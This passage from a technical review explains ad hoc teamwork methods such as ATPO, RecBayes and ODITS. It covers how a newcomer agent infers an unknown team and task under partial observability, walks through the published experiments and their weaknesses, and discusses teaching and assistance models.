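
The newcomer's belief in combination k is p(k), and b_k(x) is its belief about the state, calculated as if k were the right combination. After taking action a and observing z, the newcomer makes four calculations for every k:

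1. It predicts where the action has led: c_k(y) = Σ P_k(y | x, a) × b_k(x), summed over all states x.
2. It works out how likely the model made the observation: e_k = Σ O_k(z | y, a) × c_k(y), summed over all states y.
3. It updates its belief in the combination: new p(k) = p(k) × e_k / Σ p(j) × e_j, summed over all combinations j.
4. It updates its belief about the state: new b_k(y) = O_k(z | y, a) × c_k(y) / e_k.

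The agent uses e_k both as the evidence for combination k and to rescale the state belief inside k, so recognising the combination takes hardly any calculation beyond tracking the states. The agent then chooses its next action by mixing the stored policies in proportion to p(k).

The published formula for the third calculation has one more factor, the probability that the agent would choose action a given everything it has done and seen. The agent chooses without knowing the true combination, so this factor is the same for every k and cancels from the numerator and denominator. The agent therefore learns about the combination from what its action led to, but not from having chosen it.

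### Two pushes at the door

Suppose the newcomer at the heavy door thinks the 90% team and the 10% team are equally likely. The door starts shut and stays open once it opens, and the newcomer's sensor is right 80% of the time. The newcomer pushes and reads "shut", then pushes again and reads "open".

| | If it is the 90% team | If it is the 10% team |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the team at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
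| Chance that the door is open after the first push | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of reading "shut" | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Belief in the team after that reading | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Chance that the door is open after that reading | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Chance that the door is open after the second push | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Probability of reading "open" | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Belief in the team after that reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
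| Chance that the door is open after that reading | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The newcomer gets from 0.69 to 0.97, for example, by adding the chance that the door was still shut and then opened at the second push (0.31 × 0.9 ≈ 0.28).

The newcomer is back at even odds, because both models make this pair of readings equally likely. With the 90% team, the door most likely opened at the first push and the first reading was wrong, whereas with the 10% team, the door is most likely still shut and the second reading was wrong. The newcomer therefore has to keep a separate belief about the state for each combination. Those beliefs also affect what it learns next. If it pushes a third time and reads "open" again, its belief in the 90% team rises to 0.64.

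### The cost of a longer list

With ten combinations, the newcomer's designer solves ten POMDPs in advance, and the newcomer updates ten state beliefs at every step. Twenty combinations of the same size take twice as much work. Ribeiro and colleagues contrast this linear growth with interactive POMDPs, where they describe the computation as exponential in the number of possible teammates. An agent in an interactive POMDP has beliefs about the other agents' models as well as the state, so three teammates with ten possible models each turn every environment state into 1,000 states, and a fourth teammate makes it 10,000.

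ATPO saves computation partly by treating the team as a single unit with a fixed policy. Its computation grows linearly with the number of team and task combinations, but that number can grow fast. The four pursuit behaviours gave 20 possible teams of three, and ten behaviours would give 220. A complete library would need a POMDP for each team on each task. ATPO keeps computation low when the designer knows that only a few of these combinations will occur.

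The size of each environment matters more than the length of the list. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, which presents an earlier version of ATPO, reports that the time to prepare one POMDP grew faster than its number of states. In the larger grids, preparing a POMDP took several orders of magnitude longer than preparing an MDP. The time the agent needed to choose an action grew much more slowly.

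### What the loss bound guarantees

Ribeiro's thesis also gives a bound on how much the newcomer loses by not knowing its combination. The loss of an action is the expected return that the newcomer gives up by taking it instead of following the stored policy for the true combination. Let p_t be the newcomer's belief in the true combination at step t, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. Over T steps, the proof supports this bound:

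total loss ≤ √(T/2) × ( Σ −ln p_t + R² / (1 − γ)² ), where the sum runs over all T steps.

The thesis prints √(2/T) in front of the sum, but that smaller factor does not follow from the proof.

The term −ln p_t is 0 when the newcomer is certain of the truth, 0.69 at even odds and 2.3 when it gives the truth one chance in ten. If the newcomer becomes certain quickly enough for the sum to stop growing, its total loss grows no faster than √T and its average loss per step falls towards zero. If it stays at even odds, the sum grows by 0.69 at each step and the bound guarantees nothing useful. The bound therefore guarantees that the newcomer will help well in the long run if it recognises its combination, but does not show that it will recognise it.

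The bound is also far too loose to predict short runs. Ribeiro's experiments used a top reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.95. With these values, the second part of the formula alone comes to 20 million points over 50 steps, while the tasks are worth at most 100.

### Tests in eleven domains

Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO in 11 domains, each with two agents. They report 70 POMDPs in total, but the library sizes they list add up to 68. In an open gridworld and on five maps with walls, each agent must reach a destination. The newcomer sees only the four neighbouring cells and does not know its own position. In three versions of pursuit, it sees only the cells around it and is uncertain about the required capture positions, its teammate's behaviour or both. The power plant is the domain that BOPA cannot handle. In Overcooked, a kitchen game, the newcomer sees the whole state and passes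 onions and plates to a cook. In the other domains, its moves and sensors fail 10% to 20% of the time.

The team loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for finishing, so a team that finishes on its third step scores 98. Each agent played 32 trials per domain. ATPO's main rivals were:

- an agent with the same limited view that knew the combination and used its stored policy, which a POMDP planning method called Perseus had computed
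- an agent that had ATPO's library but picked one of the policies at random at every step
- BOPA, which saw the full state.

The last column of the table gives ATPO's scaled score, with 100% for a planner that knows both the combination and the full state.

| Domain | Combinations | Knows the combination | ATPO | Random policy from the library | BOPA | ATPO, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
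| Gridworld | 2 to 32 | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 | 93.4 | 90% |
| Pursuit, unknown task | 4 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 47.6 | 92.8 | 87% |
| Pursuit, unknown teammate | 2 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 96% |
| Pursuit, both unknown | 8 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 | 90.1 | 89% |
| Power plant | 2 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 93.8 | – | 99.7% |
| NTU map | 4 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 92% |
| ISR map | 3 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 91.7 | 92% |
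| MIT map | 3 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 99.5% |
| Pentagon map | 3 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 | 85.5 | 93% |
| CIT map | 3 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 84.9 | 94% |
| Overcooked | 4 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 24.8 | 84% |

On some maps, ATPO took about twice as long as an informed agent, despite its high scaled scores. On the ISR map, the planner that saw and knew everything finished in about 8.6 steps, the agent that knew the combination but had a limited view took 9.8, and ATPO took 18.4. The pattern on the Pentagon map was similar. On these maps, a limited view added little time for an agent that knew its combination, and nearly all of ATPO's extra time came from having to identify the combination.

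ATPO's beliefs fit this explanation. On average, the correct combination became the most likely one after five steps, and its probability reached about 70% after ten steps and 90% after twenty. In the hardest domains, it took 10 to 15 steps to become the most likely. An informed agent on the ISR map would usually have finished by then.

BOPA, which could see where its teammate was heading, finished the ISR map in 9.3 steps. Hiding the state therefore hurts the newcomer mainly by removing evidence about its teammate. Hiding the teammate's actions seems to matter less. In the 2022 experiments with Overcooked, where the state is visible, *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* compared ATPO with an agent that also saw its teammate's actions. Both identified the combination in fewer than ten steps on average, and the number of soups they helped cook did not differ significantly.

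The same experiments show why it helps to track the probability of each possible state. They included a version of BOPA that had only a limited view and treated the most likely state as the true one. This version took longer than ATPO to catch two sleeping prey, and the gap grew as the sensors and moves became less reliable.

### Where recognition made a difference

ATPO beat the agent that picked policies at random by 22 to 47 points in five domains: gridworld, the two versions of pursuit with an unknown task, and the ISR and Pentagon maps. Ribeiro and colleagues write that ATPO outperformed the random agent, but in their own results the random agent scored slightly higher on the NTU and MIT maps and in Overcooked. These differences are too small to mean much, but they show that a newcomer in those three domains gains little from recognising its combination of team and task.

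The task was uncertain in all five. Only the teammate varied in the other two domains, and there ATPO was 5 points ahead in pursuit with an unknown teammate and 3 points behind in Overcooked, with scores that varied widely between trials. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that ATPO can recognise tasks from partial observations, but weak evidence that recognising the teammate helps.

Overcooked also produced ATPO's worst result on the scaled measure. One of the four possible cooks acted at random, and even the planner with full information averaged 39 points, with a spread of about 61. Many trials evidently ended without a soup. ATPO scored about 14 points less than the planner, and three or four more failures in 32 trials would be enough to explain the gap.

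Ribeiro and colleagues also increased the gridworld library from 2 models to 32, with 32 trials at each size. ATPO's scaled score fell gradually but stayed above 70%. A score of 70% is about 27 points below the full-state planner's, or 27 extra steps in a trial of 50. Since the models differed only in their destinations, the test does not show how well ATPO would perform with a library of many similar teams.

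### What the designer has to supply

ATPO needs an expert to model every combination, including how often the sensors err. The CIT map has 4,831 states and five actions, so a full transition table has more than 116 million entries for each combination. A program can fill in the table, but only from rules that the expert knows. *RecBayes* removes the need for an expert's model by training a classifier on the newcomer's past observations.

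ATPO uses Bayes' rule, so if an event occurs that has zero probability under the model of the true team and task, ATPO permanently rules out that combination. In most of the test domains, the models included the sensor errors and failed moves that the newcomer would meet, which made this less likely. An expert modelling a real team would have to estimate how often such errors and failures happen.

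Computing time limits how large the environment can be. Perseus needed nearly 12 hours on average to compute one policy for the CIT map, and about six hours for the ISR map, which has 1,807 states. Overcooked has almost as many states, 1,730, but took only five minutes because the newcomer always knows the state, which leaves the planner far fewer beliefs to consider.

CIT was the largest environment tested, but the newcomer on its map can receive only 81 different observations. Overcooked had the most possible observations, which are simply its 1,730 states. No test combined a large number of states with rich but incomplete observations, such as those from a camera.

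### Combinations that look the same

More computing power would not help a newcomer distinguish between combinations that produce the same observations. If two models give every observation the same probability, e_k is the same for both and the odds between them never change. Suppose one team wants the heavy door open to air a room and another wants it open to carry crates through. Until the door opens, both teams push in the same way, so the newcomer can't tell from their pushing which team it has joined. This uncertainty does no harm while its only job is to push, but it matters if it should already be fetching a crate.

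The newcomer could sometimes tell two combinations of team and task apart by acting differently, for example by bringing a crate and watching whether anybody takes it. ATPO does not plan such experiments, because Perseus computes each stored policy as though the newcomer already knew which team and task it faced.

An agent can also get evidence by asking. In the power plant, the robot could ask the person for its own location or theirs, and it got an answer 80% of the time. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026) let agents exchange messages about who was doing which job in a version of Overcooked where new orders kept arriving. Their agent sends a message when it becomes too uncertain about the division of work. It treats messages as evidence, like actions, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each message would be under each division of work.

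Messages made little difference when the agents could see all the objects in the kitchen, but when they could not, agents that exchanged messages finished 18 steps sooner on average than those that did not. Groholski and colleagues ran only six trials in each setting, and sending messages carried no penalty and always succeeded. Their method also needs a teammate that can understand and answer, which an old machine or a stranger who speaks another language may not be able to do.

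## Learning to recognise teams from past experience

ATPO can recognise a combination of team and task without seeing the state, but only after an expert has written down all the probabilities. On a grid with 970,200 possible states and five actions for the newcomer, the transition table for one combination would have about 4.7 trillion entries. No expert could fill in such a table, and Perseus was already slow on far smaller maps. Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks, which are programs with many numbers that are adjusted by training on examples.

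ATPO uses its tables to turn the agent's history (everything it has done and observed so far) into a probability for each combination. A neural network can learn to do this directly from past cases where the answer is known, as a spam filter learns from messages people have already sorted. The network doesn't need a description of walls, sensors or teammates' habits.

One observation is rarely enough to recognise a team, so these networks are usually recurrent, meaning that their memory is a list of numbers updated at every step. PLASTIC-Policy, which also learned from experience, compared play with its records one moment at a time. A recurrent network can pick up patterns that span several steps, such as a teammate leaving the agent's view on one side and coming back on another.

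### What the agent has to see

*Online Ad Hoc Teamwork Under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ODITS, a method that does not use a list of teams. ODITS learns to summarise the "teamwork situation", meaning how the teammates are affecting the work at that moment, in a short list of numbers. Different teams can produce the same situation, and the situation can change during a game.

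ODITS uses two networks to produce this summary. During training, the first receives the full state and all the teammates' actions. Another network predicts the team's future reward from the summary and the newcomer's own contribution, which forces the summary to contain whatever matters for the result. The second network receives only the newcomer's last two observations, last action and last reward, and learns to produce a summary with the same information. After training, the newcomer uses only the second network.

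Gu and colleagues tested ODITS in a predator-prey game and in Save the City, where agents construct buildings and put out fires. They used reinforcement learning to produce 15 teammate policies, trained the newcomer with eight and tested it with the other seven. ODITS did better than PLASTIC and two other type-based methods, but those methods were designed for a full view and had only a partial one in these tests. ODITS did worse when the researchers replaced the inferred summary with a fixed list of random numbers, so the newcomer was using what it inferred.

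In Save the City, a single policy trained with all the teammates also beat the three methods based on types. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because one agent can finish a building alone, whereas catching prey takes two agents.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) presents PO-GPL, a family of methods for teams whose size can change. In one of the two most successful versions, a network compresses the newcomer's observations and actions into a list of numbers for each teammate. A second network estimates from these lists who is present, where they are and what they are doing. Training compares these estimates with the true values, so the newcomer needs access to the state and the actions of visible teammates during training.

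Another version keeps up to ten concrete guesses about the whole situation. It was better at detecting teammates outside the newcomer's view, but this did not make up for being worse at inferring the state and the teammates' actions, and it earned less reward.

PO-GPL relies on teammates' actions to identify a team only during training. After training, according to Rahman and colleagues, the agent has only its own observations and past actions, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as relying on teammates' actions. FEAT, a 2024 method by Fang and colleagues, builds on PO-GPL and derives its sets of teams from earlier interactions, so a designer does not have to prepare them. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, FEAT needs to see teammates' actions even after training.

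| Method | What the agent needs in training | What it needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| ATPO | Models written by an expert | Its own observations and actions |
| ODITS | The full state, teammates' actions and rewards | Its own observations, actions and rewards |
| PO-GPL | The full state, visible teammates' actions and rewards | Its own observations and actions |
| FEAT | Teammates' actions | Teammates' actions |
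| RecBayes | Its own observations, actions and rewards, and a label for each combination | Its own observations and actions |

RecBayes needs the least information about the world, but it is the only one of the four learning methods that requires the agent's records to be labelled with the exact combination of team and task. Somebody has to tell the agent during practice whenever the team or the task changes. This is easy in a warehouse, where the company decides which robots to run, but harder with a group of people who may switch jobs without saying so.

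### From labelled records to a belief

RecBayes works in four steps:

1. The agent practises with each combination in turn, learns a policy for it by trial and error, and records its own observations and actions.
2. It labels each record with the combination that produced it.
3. It trains a recurrent network, the classifier, to work out the label from the record.
4. When it joins a team, it gives the classifier each new observation and its own last action. The classifier returns a probability for every combination, and the agent mixes its stored policies in those proportions.

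The classifier's training loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1. Suppose that the same opening moves occur in 100 practice records, 70 of them with team A and 30 with team B. If the classifier gives team A the probability q after those moves, its average loss is

−0.7 × ln q − 0.3 × ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.7. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if the agent met the two teams equally often in practice and in use. The classifier can therefore approximate Bayes' rule without knowing any transition or observation probabilities. The approximation has no guarantee, because long histories almost never repeat exactly and the network has to generalise from similar ones.

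The loss formula in both versions of the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues leaves out the label. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to any classifier that is always certain, even one that is always wrong. This must be a misprint. In his thesis, Ribeiro calls the method ATLPO and describes ordinary cross-entropy with labels.

The agent can learn its policies with any method that works from partial observations. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a model-free method, PPO, and a model-based one, DreamerV3. PPO learns directly which actions bring reward, while DreamerV3 also learns to predict what will happen next and trains the policy on those predictions.

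Adding a team takes more work with RecBayes than with ATPO. An expert can add a POMDP to ATPO's library without changing the others, but a RecBayes agent needs a new policy and a classifier retrained to tell the new combination from all the old ones.

### When the agent's own actions mislead it

The agent's own actions can also mislead the classifier. In ATPO, the agent's choice of action is not evidence about the combination, because the agent chooses without knowing the combination. In RecBayes's practice records, however, the agent was using a policy trained for the correct combination, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from the agent's actions.

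Suppose the agent's policy for one task moves up 90% of the time, its policy for another does so 10% of the time, and the observations do not yet distinguish the tasks. In the practice records, nine out of ten upward moves come from the first task, so a well-trained classifier gives that task a probability of 0.9 after one upward move. In use, the agent starts with even odds on the two tasks, so it is equally likely to move up or down. If it moves up, the classifier treats this as strong evidence for the first task, and the agent then moves up again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Observations of the teammates can correct a wrong guess later, but the team loses time.

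The effect should be weaker in RecBayes than in ATLPO. Ribeiro recorded the ATLPO data after the policies had finished training, whereas the RecBayes records cover the whole practice period, including clumsy early attempts. These attempts look much the same for every task, and they also give the classifier examples of what happens when the agent stands in the wrong place. A designer could remove the effect by recording practice in which the agent chooses its policy regardless of the true combination.

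### Foraging and hunting on a grid

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in level-based foraging and predator-prey, on seven-by-seven and ten-by-ten grids. The newcomer saw an area of five by five cells around itself, about half of the smaller grid and a quarter of the larger one.

Each team followed one of three strategies. Greedy agents went to the nearest target and ignored obstacles. Others chose the most valuable target and avoided their teammates on the way. A third kind planned to encircle the target. Most tasks assigned each agent a side of the target, but one left the sides unassigned.

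The newcomer had to tell apart four tasks, three teams, or seven combinations of the two. The researchers repeated every test with three separately trained copies of each learning agent, which made 12,544 trials in all.

Ribeiro and colleagues give rough sizes for these environments. Their 970,200 states are the number of ways to place three different objects on 100 cells. The tasks seem to require four agents and one target, which could be arranged in about 9 billion ways. Their figure of up to 2^125 observations counts every black-and-white pattern of 125 cells, but most of these can never occur, because the part of the observation that shows a particular teammate marks at most one cell. With three teammates and one prey, the newcomer could receive at most about 11 million different observations, which is still thousands of times more than ATPO has handled.

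The table gives the average number of steps to finish. "Informed" agents used the same kind of learned policies as RecBayes but were told the correct combination.

| Setting | Original member | Informed, model-free | RecBayes, model-free | Informed, model-based | RecBayes, model-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging 7×7, task uncertain | 6.9 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 222.6 |
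| Foraging 7×7, team uncertain | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 86.4 |
| Foraging 7×7, both | 7.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 168.1 |
| Predator-prey 7×7, task uncertain | 9.6 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 | 17.3 | 270.7 |
| Predator-prey 7×7, team uncertain | 16.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 120.5 |
| Predator-prey 7×7, both | 12.6 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 209.4 |
| Foraging 10×10, task uncertain | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 411.8 |
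| Foraging 10×10, team uncertain | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230.2 |
| Foraging 10×10, both | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 18.8 | 35.5 | 339.0 |
| Predator-prey 10×10, task uncertain | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 |
| Predator-prey 10×10, team uncertain | 42.2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 |
| Predator-prey 10×10, both | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 353.0 |

Ribeiro and colleagues call a scaled score above 0.90 near-optimal. RecBayes was near-optimal in 10 of the 12 settings with model-free policies and in 11 of the 12 with model-based ones. All three failures were on the larger grid with an uncertain task. The comparison includes no other ad hoc method, so it does not show whether RecBayes helps a team more than ODITS or PO-GPL would.

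### High scores for slow teams

In foraging on the larger grid with an uncertain task, the team took 9.3 steps with its original member and 66.5, about seven times as many, with the model-free version of RecBayes. The newcomer still scored 0.86 because the score also takes into account how the team did with a random agent, which was 412 steps. In this setting, a newcomer would score 0.90 if the team took about 50 steps, more than five times as many as with the original member.

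The informed agent took 33.7 steps. About 33 of the team's 57 extra steps therefore came from not knowing the task. The other 24 came from weaker policies and a narrower view than that of the original member, which saw the whole grid. For the model-based version, each cause added about 12 steps. In predator-prey on the larger grid, not knowing the task added 61 steps for the model-free version, while its policies and limited view added only five.

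Ribeiro and colleagues write that both informed agents matched the original member in every setting. But in foraging on the larger grid with an uncertain task, the agents took 2.3 and 3.6 times as many steps as the original member. As in the *JaxAHT* benchmark, the learned policies fell short of the best response. In larger environments, the agent therefore has to learn good policies to choose from, as well as recognise the team and its task.

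The random agent's step count depends on the test conditions. In his thesis, Ribeiro reports the same results for his ad hoc agents on the smaller grid as in the later paper. But with an uncertain task, his random agents took only 59 steps in foraging and 51 in predator-prey, compared with 223 and 271 in the paper. A limit on the length of a trial would explain the difference. With the thesis figures, the model-free agent's scores would be 0.88 and 0.71 instead of 0.97 and 0.95 for the same play.

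Averaging over teams can also make a newcomer look better than it is. In foraging on the smaller grid with an uncertain team, the model-free version scored 0.99. The thesis gives the results for each team:

| Foraging team | With the original member | With the model-free ad hoc agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4.9 steps | 8.0 steps |
| Avoids teammates | 4.4 steps | 8.0 steps |
| Encircles the target | 15.0 steps | 10.5 steps |

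The newcomer slowed the two good teams by more than 60% and sped up the weak one, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A few very long trials can also distort an average. In predator-prey on the larger grid with an uncertain task, the model-free version took 78.7 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 186. The average and spread would be roughly the same if eleven trials in twelve had taken about 23 steps and the twelfth about 690. One trial in twelve would be long if one of the three trained copies failed at one of the four tasks, though other patterns could also fit the figures.

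The test with both team and task uncertain supports the idea that something unusual happened. Its seven combinations appear to be the four tasks and three teams from the other two tests, because in both games the informed model-based agent's average on the larger grid exactly matches its pooled average from those tests. In predator-prey, the model-free version's pooled average would be 59 steps, but it took only 26 in this test, even though it had more possibilities to choose from.

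### Why doubt about the task costs more

The newcomer recognised tasks more easily than teams. On the smaller grid, Ribeiro found that the classifier usually identified the task in under ten steps. It also rated the correct team most likely in under ten steps, but never with very high confidence. Yet in all eight comparisons with an informed agent, not knowing the task slowed RecBayes more than not knowing the team. RecBayes took 5 to 61 steps longer than the informed agent when the task was uncertain, and between 11 steps longer and one step shorter when the team was uncertain.

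In the 2026 version of the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explain that early uncertainty about the task leads more directly to poor actions than uncertainty about the team. This is plausible, because four agents that must surround a target from four assigned sides cannot finish while one is on the wrong side. Even ten steps of uncertainty is a long time, because an informed agent finishes the whole foraging task in fewer than eight.

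Another possibility is that different teams on the same task need similar help. Ribeiro suggests that the teams were hard to tell apart because their policies had much in common. If so, this could also explain why confusing them did little harm, because teams that behave alike produce similar observations and often call for similar actions. The newcomer's high scores when it was unsure which team it had joined would then be weak evidence that it had recognised the team.

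An experimenter could check this by deliberately giving the newcomer the wrong team's policy and counting the extra steps, but the RecBayes experiments include no such agent. The closest comparison comes from the ATPO experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues. In pursuit, picking stored policies at random did far less harm when only the teammate was unknown than when the task was unknown.

The *JaxAHT* benchmark also found that modelling teammates helps mainly in scenarios with distinct roles. Most of the tasks in the RecBayes experiments assign roles by specifying which side of the target each agent must take. The teams differ in how they choose a target and move towards it, which a newcomer can often follow by watching where they go.

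## Turning a belief about the team into useful help

An ad hoc agent assists a team if the team can expect a better result than if the agent did nothing. Recognising the team and predicting what it will do are only means to this end. The buyer in the computer shop, for example, could predict the team's actions perfectly while stuck in the wrong role.

Helping a team also differs from imitating the member who left. That member may have been bad at the job or lacked abilities that the newcomer has. Sometimes the most useful action is one the old member would never have had a reason to take. This is easiest to see when the newcomer already knows the team and the task and only has to plan.

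### Giving up reward to inform a partner

*To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) analyses the slot-machine case, in which an informed player can choose to earn less on its own turn to show its partner something. Its example has two robots that collect aluminium cans from beaches. The old robot can reach only two beaches, and nobody can reprogram it. Each month it tries both once, then keeps going to the one with the higher average so far. The new robot can also reach a third, better beach, and knows from a website how many cans to expect at each. The robots take turns, and each sees how many cans the other brings back.

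Suppose the three beaches yield 10, 9 and 5 cans per trip on average, and the old robot can reach only the last two. It has visited each of those once and happened to find 6 cans on the better one and 7 on the worse one, so it will go to the worse one next. Each robot has one trip left. If the new robot goes to the best beach, the pair can expect 10 + 5 = 15 cans.

The new robot could instead go to the 9-can beach. If it brings back more than 8 cans, the old robot's average for that beach rises above 7, so the old robot goes there too. If the chance of this is 60%, the pair will collect an average of 9 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 16.4 cans. An agent that imitated a good can collector would never make this trip, because a collector working alone should always go to the best beach.

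The lesson costs one can and gains four if it works, so it is worthwhile if it works more than a quarter of the time. In general, with one turn each remaining, the new robot should teach if

chance that the lesson works > (best − good) / (good − poor),

where the three words stand for the average yields of the three beaches.

Stone and Kraus proved that the new robot should never go to the poor beach, and should never demonstrate the good one when the old robot is about to go there anyway. Even when teaching is possible, it is seldom the best choice. In one example with 15 rounds to go, their algorithm computed the best action for 81,600 situations, and it was teaching in only 1,300.

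Teaching can even become less worthwhile when more turns remain. In another of Stone and Kraus's examples, the expert's own option yields 2.025 on average, the good option 2 and the poor option 1. The learner has seen a lucky 3 from the good option and a very lucky 3.4 from the poor one. With one turn each left, teaching gives up 0.025 on average for a 3.6% chance of gaining 1, so the expert should teach. With two turns left, the learner will try the poor option, get about 1, and switch on its own. A demonstration would probably yield less than 3, which could discourage the learner from switching to the good option. The pair can expect 4.025 in the final round if the expert doesn't teach first and 3.75 if it does, but Stone and Kraus print these two figures the wrong way round.

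All of this depends on knowing how the partner learns. An ad hoc agent usually has to help while it is still uncertain about its partner, so the beach robots are a best case.

### A helper that has to guess the goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes a helper that sees everything a person does but doesn't know the person's goal. The person picks the goal, such as a dish to cook, from a known list. The helper acts between the person's actions and can always choose to do nothing. Each action carries a penalty, and the helper tries to minimise the total penalty for both of them until the person reaches the goal.

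After each of the person's actions, the helper uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's goal. This requires a model of how people pursue each goal. The helper starts by assuming that people are nearly optimal, so the better an action serves a goal, the more likely a person with that goal is to take it. It then adjusts the model to the habits of the person it is helping.

To choose an action, the helper calculates

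value of a = Σ belief(g) × Q_g(a), where the sum runs over all goals g.

Q_g(a) is the result the helper could expect if the goal were g, it took action a now, and it gave the best possible help for g from then on. The helper picks the action with the highest value. When several goals are still plausible, the best choice is often to do nothing, because an action that serves one goal may set back the others.

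Twelve people tested the helper in two computer games. In the first, a player fetched wood, food or gold on a grid where every square had four doors. The player had to open each door before passing through it, but the helper could open doors ahead of time. Fern and colleagues compared the number of actions the players took with the fewest they could have needed on their own. Two versions of the helper saved 55% and 51%. In the second game, players cooked one of eight recipes, and the savings were 64% and 54%. The version that saved less in the second game tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the recipe, so waiting too long may explain some of the difference.

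In a longer paper with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) add two reference points for the first game. A helper that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Much of the benefit therefore came from recognising the goal.

Fern and colleagues also compare the helper to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits to help rather than to take over the boss's job. The comparison fits their setting, where the players could finish alone, better than it fits a team that can't finish without another member, such as three predators that need a fourth to surround their prey.

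### Three ways to act on a belief

Suppose a newcomer's team is equally likely to be heading for the left door or the right door. The newcomer has to choose a door and cannot switch later. It scores 10 points if it joins the team and nothing if it goes to the other door. It can also wait one step, which loses it 1 point but reveals where the team is going.

One option is to follow the stored policy for the likeliest team, as PLASTIC-Policy does. Another is to mix the stored policies in proportion to the belief, as Ribeiro and colleagues do in ATPO and RecBayes. Ribeiro writes the rule as

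probability of a = Σ p(k) × π_k(a), where the sum runs over all combinations k.

p(k) is the probability the newcomer assigns to combination k of team and task, and π_k is the stored policy for that combination. At even odds, both methods send the newcomer to the correct door half the time, so each earns 5 points on average.

The third option is to plan over the belief itself, treating what the newcomer will know later as part of the situation. Waiting is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, because the newcomer will know the door for certain afterwards. The table gives the average points for each method as the newcomer becomes surer of one door.

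| Belief in the likelier door | Follow the likeliest | Mix the policies | Plan over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.05 | 9.5 |

An agent that only mixes stored policies cannot discover the option of waiting. A designer prepares each policy for a case in which the newcomer knows where the team is going, and in such a case waiting only loses a point. If every stored policy gives waiting a probability of zero, any mixture of them does too. A better belief about the team doesn't solve this, and neither do better policies for the same cases.

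The mixture is also worse than following the most likely team whenever the odds are uneven, because it sometimes sends the newcomer to the less likely door. But following the most likely team can leave the newcomer stuck. In the matching game, for example, the newcomer might never try the action that exposes a copier, which it would occasionally take under a mixture.

Neither method considers how much each choice could earn. Suppose the newcomer cannot wait, and gives the left door a 60% chance and the right door 40%, but joining the team on the left is worth 1 point and joining it on the right is worth 10. Following the likeliest team earns 0.6 points on average, mixing earns 1.96, and always going right earns 4. Fern and colleagues' rule would choose the right door, because it averages the values of actions rather than the policies.

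Their rule would also wait in the original example, but its reason is questionable, because it rates each action as though the helper will know the goal from the next step onwards, whatever it does now. If standing still loses 1 point and reveals nothing, while walking to a window loses 2 and reveals the team's direction, the rule values standing still at 9 and walking to the window at 8. The newcomer therefore stands still, and because its belief has not changed, it makes the same choice at every later step. A planner over beliefs would go to the window. The rule suited Fern and colleagues' games because the person kept moving and so kept revealing the goal, even when the helper did nothing.

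How much harm mixing does depends largely on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose the doors are three steps away, each step or pause costs 1 point, and the team's first step reveals its direction. A newcomer that waits for that step earns 10 − 4 = 6 points. One that sets off at random earns 7 if it guesses correctly and 5 if it has to walk back, so it also averages 6. In most of the grid experiments with ATPO and RecBayes, an agent that went the wrong way could turn round. This may be one reason these methods did well without planning to gather information, and they might do much worse on tasks where a wrong move is final.

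### The price of planning over beliefs

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the newcomer has to consider everything it might learn as well as everything it might do. With five actions and ten possible observations, each step has 50 possible continuations, so there are 125,000 sequences to consider over three steps and more than 15 billion over six.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan for a helper who is uncertain of the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. The proof uses an artificial case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end. When people reveal their goals early, as they did in the two games, a simple rule can do nearly as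 well as the best plan.

In tests with simulated players, looking three steps ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, the same amount of planning took about 75 times as long as the simple rule and made no significant difference. These figures probably overstate how much planning helps, because the planner used the same model of the players that produced their simulated actions.

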